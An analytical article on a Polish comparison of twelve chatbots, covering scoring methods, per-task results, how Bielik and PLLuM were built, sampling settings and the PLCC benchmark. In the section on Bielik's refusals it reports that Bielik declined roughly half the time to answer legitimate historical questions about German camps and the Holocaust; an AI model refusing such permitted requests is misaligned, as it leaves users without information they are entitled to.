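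The run-off, which Jeleśniański set up after seeing the volunteers' preliminary results, added new answers. It compared Gemini with more advanced variants of its rivals: GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 Expert. He was the only rater, so no scores could be trimmed, and he almost certainly knew which models he was marking. He says readers should compare the run-off scores only with his own earlier marks, not with the panel's. Gemini's win is a little more convincing because he was known to prefer OpenAI.

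### Other ways of scoring

Jeleśniański asked for marks, though he also considered pairwise voting, the method of the website Arena, where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Voters don't need to agree on what a 7 means, and strict and lenient people count the same. He rejected it because some answers in his test were so close that the choice would have been partly random. Such randomness evens out over many votes, but he had only eleven people. Twelve chatbots form 66 pairs, so comparing every pair once on each of the twenty tasks would have taken 1,320 comparisons. Votes also show only which of two answers is better, so they could not have shown, as the marks did, that the humour was poor across the board.

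In rule-based scoring, a program checks whether an answer contains the required words. This is cheap, and the same answer always gets the same mark. *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models* (Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues, 2025) reports that running all 600 questions of its benchmark, PLCC, on GPT-4o cost less than a dollar. But such a program can't assess whether an email is tactful, and it depends on people writing the rules correctly. Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues replaced 28 tasks and substantially changed another 57 after a trial run of a later benchmark, which has 900 tasks with images, sound and documents (*PUMA*, 2026).

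A language model can also score the answers. It can read long answers without getting tired, but its scores are less reliable when they depend on taste. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared panels of people with panels of models. Both kinds of panel had a reliability of about 0.97 when rating how similar two sentences were. On open-ended questions, reliability was 0.90 for the people and 0.63 for the models.

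The order of the answers also affects models used as judges, often more than it affects people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model judges gave the same verdict in only 64.8 per cent of comparisons when the two answers swapped places. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first on 21 of 29 questions. Many of these judges were small or old models, and the best current ones may do better.

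Agreement among model judges can also mislead. In *M-GATE* (2026), the scores of three newer models correlated at about 0.8 with one another but mostly at 0.6 to 0.7 with human raters' scores, so the models shared scoring tendencies that people did not. Model judges would have posed a further problem in the Oxido test, because the obvious candidates, such as GPT or Gemini, were also being tested.

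A human panel was the right choice for the eight tasks that depend on taste. For the seven with an answer key, one careful person with time to check the facts would have done better than eleven in a hurry. Averaging the panel's marks won't correct for a wrong founding date that they all overlook.

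## Where each model finished, overall and by task

Gemini 3.1 Pro won the Oxido test with an average of 8.13 out of 10. Qwen and Llama took the next two places, and ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Copilot followed with similar scores. DeepSeek came next, followed by the four European models: Mistral, Bielik (6.38), PLLuM (5.95) and EuroLLM. Jeleśniański shows the averages in charts. XYZ printed four of the averages, including 7.66 for GPT-5.2, the model in ChatGPT.

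Based on the ranking, Qwen and Llama must have scored between 7.66 and 8.13, and DeepSeek and Mistral between 6.38 and 7.66. The average of all twelve chatbots, calculated from the category averages, was about 7.0, so Bielik finished 0.6 points below average and PLLuM about one point below.

The table adds the results of Jeleśniański's second count, which gives up to two points per task.

| Place by average | Chatbot | Points, all 20 tasks | Points, 10 work tasks |
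|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini | 23 | 12 |
| 2–3 | Qwen | 23 | 12 |
| 2–3 | Llama | 22 | 11 |
| 4–7 | Claude | 22 | 12 |
| 4–7 | ChatGPT | 21 | 10 |
| 4–7 | Copilot | 20 | 13 |
| 4–7 | Grok | 18 | 10 |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 13 | 5 |
| 9 | Mistral | 11 | 6 |
| 10 | Bielik | 11 | 6 |
| 11 | PLLuM | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | EuroLLM | 6 | 3 |

The two leading chatbots earned only 23 of the 40 possible points. Seven chatbots scored 18 or more, and the other five scored 13 or fewer. The work tasks show the same gap, between 10 and 6 points. DeepSeek is in the lower group with the European chatbots, so the split is not entirely geographic. Jeleśniański advises readers to look at groups of products first and single models second.

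Two of the top three chatbots were free. Jeleśniański had expected Qwen to do well, but not this well. Both Qwen and Llama placed much lower in the PLCC ranking he quotes for comparison. He warns readers not to cancel their subscriptions because of one test.

### EuroLLM came last

The Polish models finished near the bottom, but EuroLLM finished below both of them. EuroLLM returned errors when Jeleśniański asked it for a list of Polish IT companies. A perfect answer would have raised its average by at most 0.45, enough to overtake PLLuM only if it was already close behind. It would also have added two points, but EuroLLM would still have been last on points, with eight to PLLuM's nine.

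XYZ's claim that the Polish models did "significantly worse in Polish than their Western counterparts" is also too sweeping. The Western models include Mistral, which is French, and EuroLLM. Mistral had a higher average than Bielik but the same number of points, both overall and on work tasks.

The Polish models finished far behind the six American chatbots and Qwen, but much closer to DeepSeek. DeepSeek scored only two points more than Bielik overall and one point fewer for work. Ranked by work points alone, Bielik tied for eighth with Mistral, and PLLuM tied for tenth with DeepSeek.

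### Tasks about Poland

The Polish models, Bielik and PLLuM, scored lowest on the half of the test that deals with Poland, where one might expect them to do best. Bielik got 5 points and PLLuM 4, compared with 8 for DeepSeek and 11 each for Gemini, ChatGPT, Llama and Qwen. These scores are the totals minus the work points.

The task of quoting *Pan Tadeusz* contributed to the Polish models' low ranking. Seven chatbots averaged 7 or more on it, while the other five failed completely and scored far lower. Jeleśniański doesn't name the five in his text, but Kondracki accepted in his XYZ interview that Bielik can't quote the poem, and said that PLLuM doesn't have it stored either. Only four of the chatbots tested were European, so at least one of those that failed was American or Chinese.

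A failure like this can lower a chatbot's overall average by about 0.4 points, compared with a total gap of 1.28 points between ChatGPT and Bielik.

In task 2a, the chatbots had to correct a Polish text full of errors. Llama got the highest mark and was the only one to reach 7. EuroLLM finished around the middle, ahead of both Bielik and PLLuM. The Polish models' results are harder to excuse here than in the task with the missing poem. Kondracki calls Bielik "fantastic for working with text in Polish", and this task tests that about as directly as any of the twenty.

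Still, it was one text, and the scorers disagreed widely about the results. Showing that EuroLLM has better Polish than Bielik would require many more texts. In the other language task, choosing the correct word in each of three pairs, EuroLLM instead had by far the lowest score. Only one other chatbot averaged below 7, so at least one of the Polish models did well.

On current facts about Poland, Qwen was clearly ahead, followed mostly by commercial models. Bielik did noticeably better than PLLuM, and DeepSeek did very badly. Only five chatbots scored 7 or higher. Part of the mark depended on whether a scorer agreed with the chatbot's choice of the funniest and the wisest Pole.

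Both Polish models, Bielik and PLLuM, handled the deduction tasks well. Mistral and EuroLLM were the weakest at working out the train's route, and the other ten chatbots all averaged at least 7. In the riddle about the entrepreneur, the seven leaders averaged above 8.5 and the other five between 7 and 8.5. Bielik and PLLuM evidently know enough Polish geography and recent history to reason with it, though the leaders did better.

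No chatbot excelled on Christmas customs. Ten of the twelve reached 7, but none mentioned unprompted that the customs differ between regions, though a model built in Poland might have been expected to.

### Bielik's refusals

Eleven of the twelve chatbots, including PLLuM and EuroLLM, averaged at least 7 on the questions about the camps and the Holocaust. Jeleśniański was satisfied that they told the history correctly. Bielik was the exception because it refused to answer.

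Jeleśniański's later attempts showed that the model had the information and failed to give it only about half the time. He thinks this should be easy to fix.

This is still a bad failure for users. Someone who asks in Polish about German camps on Polish soil has an even chance of getting a refusal in English, although the model's selling point is its Polish.

The refusal also lowered Bielik's place in the points table. An answer as good as PLLuM's would have earned at least one point and put Bielik ahead of Mistral, with 12. It would also have widened Bielik's lead over PLLuM, which narrowed the gap on this task.

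### Tasks about work

Law and tax was the Polish models' best work category. Nine chatbots, including Bielik and PLLuM, averaged above 8.5 on the VAT question. DeepSeek and Mistral were partly wrong, and EuroLLM invented tax reliefs. Gemini and ChatGPT led on the consumer-law problem, EuroLLM was again the weakest, and every other chatbot scored at least 7.

The Polish models kept up with much larger ones on two questions of Polish law, and on VAT they beat two foreign competitors that finished above them overall. The questions were fairly simple, though. On Jeleśniański's summary page, Jakub Ferek, an IT lawyer who teaches for Oxido, warns that language models, especially open ones, often invent statutes or rulings and should be treated like an untrained legal assistant.

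PLLuM's results on Polish companies varied most. Its list of five IT companies scored about as well as those of the commercial models. Most chatbots chose from the same few names, chiefly Comarch, LiveChat, Asseco and CD Projekt. PLLuM added two that Jeleśniański saw nowhere else, the games marketplace G2A and Silentium, which it described incorrectly. The panel liked the list despite this mistake, which a scorer in a hurry may not have caught.

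On the second company task, about the most innovative Polish companies, PLLuM clearly failed, while the other chatbots got fairly similar marks. Jeleśniański doesn't say which part of the task went wrong. PLLuM may have chosen poor companies, which would show a gap in knowledge, or it may not have labeled its reasons as fact or opinion, which would be a failure to follow instructions.

PLLuM earned at least four of its five work points on law and the company list, with two for VAT, at least one for consumer law and at least one for the list. It earned at most one point on the two emails, two management tasks and two marketing tasks combined. Bielik's points were less concentrated, with at least three of its six from law and up to three from other tasks.

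PLLuM fell furthest behind on tasks where the scorers judged tone, persuasion and advice. The leaders varied by task. Gemini, Grok and Claude wrote the best emails, although the marks were close. DeepSeek did well on the solar-panel offer, while Qwen placed in the middle. Only Claude, Qwen and Copilot reached 7 for their advice to a future entrepreneur.

In the Kraków bagel task, Qwen wrote the best presentation. Jeleśniański lists six other models that did fairly well, including EuroLLM but neither of the Polish models.

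### Good at riddles, bad at jokes

Jeleśniański also gives an average for each category across all twelve chatbots.

| Category | Average | Who stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 8.4 | Grok, with 9.9 on the entrepreneur riddle |
| Law and tax | 8.2 | Gemini and ChatGPT on consumer law |
| Companies | 7.4 | PLLuM, well on one task and badly on the other |
| Emails | 7.3 | Gemini, Grok and Claude |
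| Facts | 7.1 | Qwen on current facts |
| Marketing | 7.1 | Qwen on the bagels, Claude on the train advert |
| Management | 6.8 | Claude, Qwen and Copilot on advice to a founder |
| Culture | 6.6 | Seven chatbots that could quote the poem |
| Language | 6.6 | Llama on text correction |
| Humour | 4.4 | Gemini on both tasks |

In his summary, Jeleśniański concludes that the models handled work better than social and cultural matters. They averaged 7.36 in the five work categories and 6.62 in the other five, but most of that difference comes from their low scores for humour. Without humour, the other four categories average 7.18, less than 0.2 points below the work average.

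No chatbot reached 7 on either humour task. For the joke meant to make every Pole laugh, Gemini came first, followed by Grok and Claude. The other nine averaged below 5, including Bielik and PLLuM, whose Polish training gave them no visible advantage. Llama's joke divided the scorers more than most. Like quite a few of the others, it relied on unflattering stereotypes about Poles, which Jeleśniański took into account in his own marks.

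Kondracki would accept most of this. He told XYZ that ChatGPT and Bielik both fail at writing lyrics for disco polo, a simple and very popular kind of Polish dance music, because language models are bad at rhyme. He finds it odd that a model can imitate Hemingway but can't write a jingle that a schoolchild could.

Jeleśniański suggests that humour may be the ultimate test of whether AI can match people. His data isn't enough to judge this, because the file contained no jokes by human authors. Nobody knows how the same panel would have scored a professional comedian who had to amuse every Pole with one joke, and the score might not have been much above 5.

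### The run-off

Gemini also won the run-off, which Jeleśniański scored alone. Claude was the only rival that clearly improved with a more advanced variant. Opus 4.6 did much better than Sonnet 4.6 had done in the main test. GPT-5.4 Thinking, released only days before the report, did slightly better than GPT-5.2. Jeleśniański concludes that using Google's most powerful variant in the main test did not significantly affect the final ranking.

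That is reasonable for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. But the run-off left out Qwen, which had tied with Gemini on points, and Llama, which had come next closest. If either had a stronger variant, it was not compared with Gemini.

The Polish models weren't in the run-off either, so it didn't affect their places. Bielik would have more to offer in a repeat because version 3.1 has reasoning that can be switched on and off, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Poland’s Bielik announces new 11B AI model* (2026).

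## Whether web access, size and settings explain the low scores

Kondracki thinks Bielik scored low on the Oxido test because it could not search the web as ChatGPT can, its model is many times smaller, and nobody had adjusted its settings to the tasks. He compared the test to a race between an F-16 and a van. ChatGPT also has a reasoning system, he told XYZ, while Bielik is mostly an engine that companies build into their own software.

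PLLuM's unnamed defender also objects to the differences in size and web access. The defender adds that Jeleśniański picked the models without clear criteria and that nobody can reproduce the test.

The complaint about criteria is mistaken, since Jeleśniański's report sets them out. But he concedes that the twelve are "not exactly from the same tier".

The objections about search, size and settings don't refute Jeleśniański's claim that a person who types such tasks into the public web pages gets worse answers from the European chatbots, because a visitor to Bielik's page gets Bielik as it is there. They are much stronger against the reading in the headlines, that the ranking shows how well Polish models handle Polish, or even how clever they are.

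### Web search and the missing poem

Kondracki's main example is *Pan Tadeusz*. A model with web search only has to copy the lines it finds, while a model without it has to rebuild them one token at a time. A token is the piece of text a model reads or writes in a single step, often shorter than a word.

Bielik needs a lot of tokens for Polish. It still uses the vocabulary of the older French model it grew out of, and Ociepa and colleagues counted 3.22 tokens per word when they ran the preamble of the Polish constitution through that vocabulary. The first twelve lines of *Pan Tadeusz* have 84 words, so at the same rate Bielik has to get about 270 tokens right in a row. With a 99 per cent chance of success at each token, it would complete the passage without a mistake only about 7 per cent of the time. With 99.9 per cent, it would succeed about 76 per cent of the time. (This treats each token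 as a separate draw, which is a simplification.)

Large models have an advantage here even without web access. Kocoń and colleagues cite research by Carlini and others, who found that models memorise more text when they are larger and when the text is repeated in their training data. Both Polish teams removed duplicates from their data, which is sound practice but also removes some of the repetition that would help a model memorise a famous poem. Training a model on the whole dataset several times is no solution either. When the PLLuM team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text four times, the version from the first pass did best in their evaluation and the version from the fourth did worst.

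Kondracki is right that failing to quote a poem is little evidence of how good a model's Polish is. He says Bielik will quote accurately once someone connects it to the internet or a library. His claim that the foreign models simply pulled the lines from the web is less well supported. Jeleśniański let chatbots search if they could, but he didn't record which answers drew on a search. Some of the largest models may well have memorised the opening of *Pan Tadeusz*, and at least one American or Chinese chatbot failed the task anyway.

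Search may also have helped with current facts, companies and law. Jeleśniański attributes the models' progress on legal questions partly to internet access. But both Polish models averaged above 8.5 on the VAT question, so search was hardly essential for that one.

Web access would have helped much less with several other tasks, such as writing humour and correcting a text full of errors. Gemini beat Bielik on both humour tasks, and even EuroLLM scored higher than Bielik and PLLuM on the correction task.

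### How much two failed tasks can explain

The published averages are enough to put an upper limit on how many points Bielik lost through its two conspicuous failures, the poem and the refused Holocaust questions. All twenty tasks count equally, so Gemini's average lead of 1.75 over Bielik equals 35 points across the test (1.75 × 20), and ChatGPT's lead of 1.28 equals 25.6 points.

Each task is scored from 1 to 10, so two chatbots can differ by at most 9 points on a task. To close Gemini's 35-point lead, Bielik would need at least four tasks on which Gemini scored 10 and Bielik scored 1, and to close ChatGPT's lead it would need at least three such tasks.

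Leaving out the two failed tasks shrinks the gap by at most 18 points. On the other 18 tasks, Gemini would still lead by at least 17 points (0.94 per task) and ChatGPT by at least 7.6 points (0.42 per task). The table includes the same calculation for PLLuM, leaving out only the poem because PLLuM answered the Holocaust questions.

| Lead | Per task | In total | Fewest tasks that could account for it | Smallest lead without the failed tasks |
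|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini over Bielik | 1.75 | 35.0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT over Bielik | 1.28 | 25.6 | 3 | 0.42 |
| Gemini over PLLuM | 2.18 | 43.6 | 5 | 1.82 |
| ChatGPT over PLLuM | 1.71 | 34.2 | 4 | 1.33 |

These are minimums, and the true leads without the failed tasks are probably larger, because a 9-point difference would require nearly all the scorers to give one answer a 10 and the other a 1. Still, a lead of 0.42 over 18 tasks could be due to chance. If so, the poem and the refusal might account for most of the gap between Bielik and ChatGPT, but not for Gemini's lead.

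The calculation limits the effect of two tasks but doesn't measure the effect of search, which had nothing to do with the refusal and may have mattered in other tasks. Eight of the twenty tasks depend heavily on facts that a chatbot could look up: the poem, Christmas customs, current facts, the Holocaust questions, the two company tasks and the two legal ones. Bielik scored above 8.5 on VAT and at least 7 on consumer law, so Gemini can have gained at most 4.5 points on those two combined. For search to explain Gemini's entire lead, Gemini would have had to beat Bielik by an average of about five points on the other six. That is hard to believe, since Jeleśniański describes the results for Christmas customs and innovative companies as fairly even. ChatGPT would have needed an average lead of 3.5 points, which is easier to believe because Bielik failed two of the six.

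### How Bielik 3.0 was built

Both Polish models started from older models by the French company Mistral, whose current chatbot ranked just above them. Their developers adapted the Mistral models to Polish because training a new model from scratch takes far more text and computing time.

For Bielik, Ociepa and colleagues took Mistral 7B v0.2, which has about 7 billion parameters arranged in 32 layers. A layer is one stage of calculation, and every token passes through all of them in turn. The team made the model larger by a method called depth up-scaling:

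1. They made two copies of the 32 layers.
2. They cut the last seven layers from the first copy and the first seven from the second.
3. They joined the two remaining stacks of 25, which gave 2 × (32 − 7) = 50 layers and about 11 billion parameters.

(According to the paper's text, eight layers were cut at each side, but that would leave 48, and the paper's diagram shows seven.) Layers 8 to 25 of the original now occur twice. The copies contain no new knowledge, but they give the model more capacity, which further training can use.

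That further training used 1.1 trillion tokens. Just over 54 per cent of the documents were in Polish, 20.5 per cent were in English, and the rest were in thirty other languages. The Polish sources included court rulings, parliamentary debates, scientific papers and web forums. Most of the training used passages of about 8,000 tokens. Later the team switched to longer documents so that Bielik could process a long contract or report.

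A model at this stage can continue a text but is not yet very good at answering requests. The team therefore trained it on 20 million instructions and dialogues with suitable replies, some written by people and others generated by models. They then gave it preference training on 114,000 pairs of better and worse answers, which makes the model more likely to produce the better kind.

Finally, the team used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for correct solutions. The 143,000 problems covered logic, mathematics, science and tool use. All had answers that a program could check, so this stage did not include tasks such as writing jokes or tactful emails. The training with tools supports Kondracki's point about search, because version 3.0 had already practised calling outside programs. Whether users benefit depends on which tools the chat page connects to the model.

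### How PLLuM 8x7B was built

The PLLuM team built PLLuM 8x7B from Mixtral 8x7B, a Mistral model with eight experts in each layer. A small router in each layer picks which experts handle each token. The model has 47 billion parameters, according to the model card by Kocoń and colleagues, but only about 13 billion are used for each token. It can therefore store more information than a 13-billion-parameter model with a similar amount of calculation per token, but it needs enough memory for all 47 billion parameters.

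Because of copyright, the team could use only about 30 billion tokens of Polish text for the versions with an open licence. For the non-commercial versions, they used the full collection of about 140 billion. The team then did instruction tuning with about 58,000 examples, followed by preference training on answers that Polish annotators had ranked or rated.

| | Bielik 11B v3.0 | PLLuM 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
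| Starting model | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Mixtral 8x7B v0.1 |
| Parameters | 11 billion | 47 billion, about 13 billion active |
| Further training | 1.1 trillion tokens | About 30 or 140 billion tokens, depending on licence |
| Instruction examples | 20 million | About 58,000 |
| Preference data | 114,000 examples | More than 57,000 pairs |

Bielik had at least seven times as much further training as PLLuM and over 300 times as many instruction examples. These counts exaggerate the difference, because people wrote a large share of PLLuM's examples by hand, and one good example can be as useful as many machine-made ones. Still, the difference may plausibly explain why PLLuM lagged behind Bielik despite having four times as many parameters.

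PLLuM's 8x7B model may also have missed a useful training step. The team ended the main training of several other PLLuM models with about 500 million tokens of especially good text, while making gradually smaller adjustments to the parameters. They call the resulting improvement very significant. Their list of models shows this step for the 8-, 12- and 70-billion-parameter models but not for the 8x7B.

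Oxido may not have tested exactly this model. Jeleśniański's label, "PLLuM 8x7B-2025", doesn't identify the licence or build the website used. The PLLuM page on Hugging Face also describes a newer set of models from December 2025, two months before he collected the answers. His result may therefore reflect the demo page more than the best the consortium could offer.

### What more Polish text can and cannot add

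Further training clearly improved the models' Polish. On the Polish language tasks that Ociepa and colleagues used to monitor their work, the original Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 38.81 and the Bielik 3.0 base model scored 55.16, though some of that gain may come from the extra layers. More text did not always help. The base model of Bielik's second version has the same architecture as Bielik 3.0 and scored 58.14, although it was trained on only about a fifth as much text. Bielik 3.0 had to divide its capacity among many more languages.

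Polish preference data also helped. Kocoń and colleagues found that models trained on English or mixed preferences tended to pick up unnatural phrasing and sometimes missed the Polish context. They got the best results with answers judged by their own annotators.

The PLLuM team found it harder to give a model knowledge than grammar when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on their full collection of Polish text. The model wrote grammatical Polish, which would have made it seem much better informed than it was, but it invented facts and did badly on their tests. They think the model had too little training text, since developers of leading models use trillions of tokens.

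A small model also has little room to store facts. Bielik was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. At the 2.4 characters per token that Ociepa and colleagues measured for Polish, that is about 2.6 trillion characters, or roughly 2.6 terabytes of plain text. The model's parameters take up 22 gigabytes, less than a hundredth of that, so it cannot store the full text. It keeps patterns that recur often, such as case endings and common phrases, along with well-known facts. It is more likely to lose obscure facts, such as who founded a mid-sized software company.

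Results for the Llama 3.1 models show how much size affects factual knowledge. On Polish specialist exams for doctors, Ociepa and colleagues list 40.6 per cent for the model with 8 billion parameters, 61.75 per cent for the one with 70 billion and 69.2 per cent for the one with 405 billion. Bielik, with 11 billion, got about 50 per cent. It did better than its size alone would suggest, but the two larger Llama models scored much higher without any special training in Polish.

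Bielik's small size is therefore a good reason to doubt that the low scores prove its engineers incompetent, but size explains the ranking less well. Earlier DeepSeek V3 models have 685 billion parameters, about sixty times as many as Bielik, yet DeepSeek-V3.2 earned only two more points than Bielik in the Oxido test. EuroLLM has twice as many parameters as Bielik and came last. PLLuM, which is also Polish and larger than Bielik, finished below it too. Training data and the way developers teach a model to answer evidently matter as well.

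Extra reasoning probably explains little of the gap between the Polish models and ChatGPT, at least. When Jeleśniański switched to more advanced variants in the run-off, he saw a clear improvement only in Claude.

The makers cannot rely on Polish training alone to make up for size. In *Benchmark PUMA*, Wilkowski (2026) concludes from a later test of Polish culture that adapting a model to the Polish context is not enough. He asks whether Poland should build specialised models for its offices, researchers and museums instead of general ones. Kondracki seems to want both, since he stresses the advantages of a compact model but also plans a far larger one.

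### Temperature and system prompts

Kondracki calls the settings the fundamental problem with the study. He says small models need someone to configure them for each task, while large systems adjust themselves using other models or the user's history.

One of these settings is the temperature, which controls how adventurous a model's choice of words is. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability *p*, and the software draws one. A temperature *T* changes the probabilities before the draw:

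new probability of token *i* = *pᵢ*^(1/*T*) / Σ *pⱼ*^(1/*T*)

The denominator sums over all tokens so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, these stay the same. At 0.7, the value in the example code on PLLuM's model card, the probability of the most likely token rises to 81 per cent. At 0.2 that token is chosen almost every time, and at 1.5 its probability drops to 59 per cent.

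A low temperature suits a quotation or a tax rate, where one wrong token can ruin the answer. A higher temperature gives more variety, which may help with a joke or a slogan. But changing the temperature can't supply a line of verse that the model never stored. If the model gives a wrong word the highest probability, a low temperature makes it choose that word more consistently.

Bielik's inconsistent responses to the Holocaust questions look like the result of random sampling. With the temperature close to zero, Bielik would have responded in nearly the same way every time, though it might have refused every time.

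Another important setting is the system prompt, a set of instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's message, usually hidden from the user. The operator might use it to tell the model to reply in Polish, keep answers short or ask when something is unclear. Operators can also put a filter between the user and the model. Kocoń and colleagues built one for PLLuM, called Guard, which can add instructions, have the model revise an answer or replace the answer with a refusal.

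Jeleśniański doesn't report the chatbots' temperatures or system prompts, or whether ChatGPT could draw on his earlier conversations. Kondracki's objection is therefore a fair reason not to treat Bielik's 6.38 as a measurement of the model. But Kondracki gives no figure for how much better Bielik would do with suitable settings, and PLLuM's model card says only that results may vary with settings.

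The need for different settings is a poor defence of the chat page. Jeleśniański used the official chatbots of both Polish projects, whose makers chose the default settings. They could hardly expect an ordinary visitor to know that a joke needs a different temperature from a VAT question. If the same settings don't suit all tasks, the makers could have the page adjust them automatically or offer a few modes.

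### Can anyone repeat the test?

The test had no peer review, as PLLuM's defender says, and Jeleśniański's offer to share the prompts with universities only partly answers that complaint. Even with the prompts, a researcher could not recreate the test of 24 February, because companies keep replacing the models in their chatbots. The Polish entries are easier to preserve. Anyone can still download Bielik 3.0, but not the settings its web page used that day.

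The test is hard to repeat, so its exact scores are less reliable, for Gemini as much as for Bielik. This does not explain why the Polish models scored low, because such a test could just as easily have scored them too high.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much each cause contributed, a researcher would have to change them one at a time. The comparison could include Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, Bielik with 4.5 and 11 billion, and PLLuM with 12 and 70 billion. Each model would do the twenty tasks without search, then with the same search engine and the same limit on how much text it may read. Collecting three answers per task in each condition would reduce the influence of luck and produce 7 × 2 × 20 × 3 = 840 answers. Repeating everything with the makers' recommended settings would double the number to 1,680, seven times as many as Oxido's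 panel had to mark. A checker with an answer key could mark the factual tasks, leaving the emails and jokes to the panel.

If the gap between Bielik and the largest Llama closed on factual tasks once both models could search, missing knowledge would have been its main cause. If Llama stayed ahead on emails and text correction, its size or training would have to explain the lead. Comparing models within a family, such as the three Llamas, would give the best estimate of the effect of size, because their developers trained them in much the same way.

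Part of this would be easy to start because PolQA, a collection of questions from a Polish television quiz, already exists in versions with and without supporting text. Smits and Walkowiak (2026) used 1,000 of its questions to compare models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Bielik and PLLuM, in a system that supplied passages from Polish Wikipedia. They report that the results challenge the usual assumptions about the benefits of size. But because every model received passages, the comparison can't show how much the passages helped. Quiz questions also don't test whether a model can write a tactful email.

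Newer versions of Bielik may provide some of the missing evidence. Warsaw Business Journal reports that version 3.1 still has 11 billion parameters, so comparing it with 3.0 would show what new training can achieve without a larger model. eGospodarka.pl's *Bielik 3.1* reports gains of up to 45 percentage points on tests that involve planning steps and using tools. The same article mentions work on a Bielik with more than 100 billion parameters. Kondracki has announced a model about ten times the size of the present one, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Polski model AI chce wejść do europejskiej czołówki. Twórcy ujawniają plany* (2026). If his team trains it on similar text, testing it and the 11-billion-parameter version on the same tasks, both with search off, would show how much of Bielik's low score was due to its size.

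## What other Polish-language tests find

Several Polish benchmarks predate the Oxido test. KLEJ, a collection of language-processing tasks, dates from 2020, and the Open PL LLM Leaderboard from 2024. *LLMzSzŁ* (Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues, 2025) presented almost 19,000 questions from Polish national exams. Two months later, Dadas and colleagues published PLCC, with 600 questions on Polish language and culture. Jassem's team claimed that theirs was the first comprehensive Polish benchmark of that size, and Dadas's team claimed that theirs was the first to test cultural knowledge.

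In his *LLM ranking report 2026 on content generation in the Polish language* (2026), Jeleśniański makes the narrower claim that his study stands apart because people judged the answers and the prompts called for open-ended ones. Dadas and colleagues mention an earlier example of this approach, a Polish version of the voting site Chatbot Arena. The Oxido test added a single panel marking open answers from chatbots as sold, whereas the older benchmarks mostly test bare models.

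### How PLCC marks an answer

PLCC is the most useful of the other tests here, partly because Jeleśniański compares his own results with it. Dadas and three colleagues at the National Information Processing Institute wrote 100 questions in each of six categories: history, geography, culture and tradition, art and entertainment, grammar, and vocabulary. Most Poles could answer some of the questions, while others concern a single region or an ethnic minority. The vocabulary questions tend to be about rare words, slang and dialect.

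About half the questions are closed, so the model has to pick items from a list or match two sets. The rest usually need one sentence containing a particular fact. Most prompts also require a brief answer without comment.

Dadas and colleagues send each question on its own, without a system prompt and at a temperature of 0. A program then removes punctuation, turns capitals into small letters and reduces every word to its dictionary form. Polish needs that last step because nouns change their endings: "in Kraków" is *w Krakowie*. After this the program applies the rules attached to the question, which can be of four kinds:

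- **Include:** certain words or phrases must occur. The rule can accept alternatives, or ask for a minimum or maximum number of items.
- **Exclude:** certain words or phrases must not occur.
- **Order:** the first mentions of certain words must come in a set order.
- **Pattern:** the original, unreduced text must contain a given pattern of characters. The program can count the matches, require them to be equally long, and look them up in a Polish dictionary.

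An answer earns its point only if it satisfies every rule for that question. There are no half points.

An invented example is the question "Which of these cities lie on the Vistula: Toruń, Poznań, Kraków, Wrocław? List them in the order in which the river reaches them." The correct answer is Kraków, then Toruń. An answer would be correct if it followed three rules: include Kraków and Toruń, exclude Poznań and Wrocław, and put Kraków before Toruń.

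| Answer | After reduction | Include | Exclude | Order | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Najpierw w Krakowie, potem w Toruniu.* (First in Kraków, then in Toruń.) | najpierw w kraków potem w toruń | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 |
| *Toruń, Kraków.* | toruń kraków | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| *Kraków.* | kraków | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0 |
| *Kraków i Toruń. Poznań leży nad Wartą.* (Kraków and Toruń. Poznań lies on the Warta.) | kraków i toruń poznań leżeć nad warta | Pass | Fail | Pass | 0 |

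The last answer and its extra fact are both correct, but the mention of Poznań breaks the exclude rule. This is why the prompts include a request for brevity, and a model that ignores it can lose points for a correct answer. A pattern rule would suit other questions, such as a request for three Polish words ending in *-arz*. The program would look for three matches and check that each is a real word, like *piekarz* (baker) or *lekarz* (doctor).

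Rules like these seldom reject a good answer. For PUMA, a later benchmark that uses the same approach, Dadas and colleagues read every failed answer from four runs of 600 questions each. They found 17 in total that deserved a point, or between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the questions in each run. They did not look for wrong answers that happened to satisfy the rules.

### PLCC results since early 2025

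The first results covered models available at the end of 2024. An experimental version of Gemini led with 83 per cent, just ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 came first with 69.17 and Bielik 2.3 second with 62.17, ahead of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 60. Mistral 7B, which is closely related to the model Bielik was developed from, scored 21.83. Dadas and colleagues reasonably concluded that training on Polish text helps.

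The benefit was uneven, though. Bielik 2.3 beat the large Llama model 61 to 43 on vocabulary but lost to it 49 to 57 on grammar, Bielik's weakest category.

Bielik 3.0, the version in the Oxido test, scored 71.83, or 431 correct answers out of 600. Ociepa and colleagues, who built it, rank it first among the open models they compared, but the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking got only one fewer question right, and an updated DeepSeek-V3 only five fewer. If the 600 questions are a sample of all the questions one might ask about Poland, a score of 71.83 has a standard error of √(0.718 × 0.282 / 600), or about 1.8 points. The 95 per cent margin is then about 3.6 points either way, which is much larger than the gaps between the three models, so they are effectively level.

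Newer open models have almost certainly overtaken Bielik 3.0 since then. Codesota's *PLCC*, a copy of the leaderboard on a site that collects benchmark results, lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with scores of 94 in geography and 90 in history. To pass Bielik overall, it would need to answer 248 of the other 400 questions correctly, and the original DeepSeek-V3 answered 259 of them correctly.

Gemini 3.1 Pro led PLCC with 97 per cent by May 2026, according to Codesota's *Polish, measured honestly* (2026). The highest-scoring model from another company was GPT-5.4, with 92.17 per cent, and Grok 4 had 90.5. Gemini got only 18 questions wrong, so PLCC has little room left to distinguish the best models.

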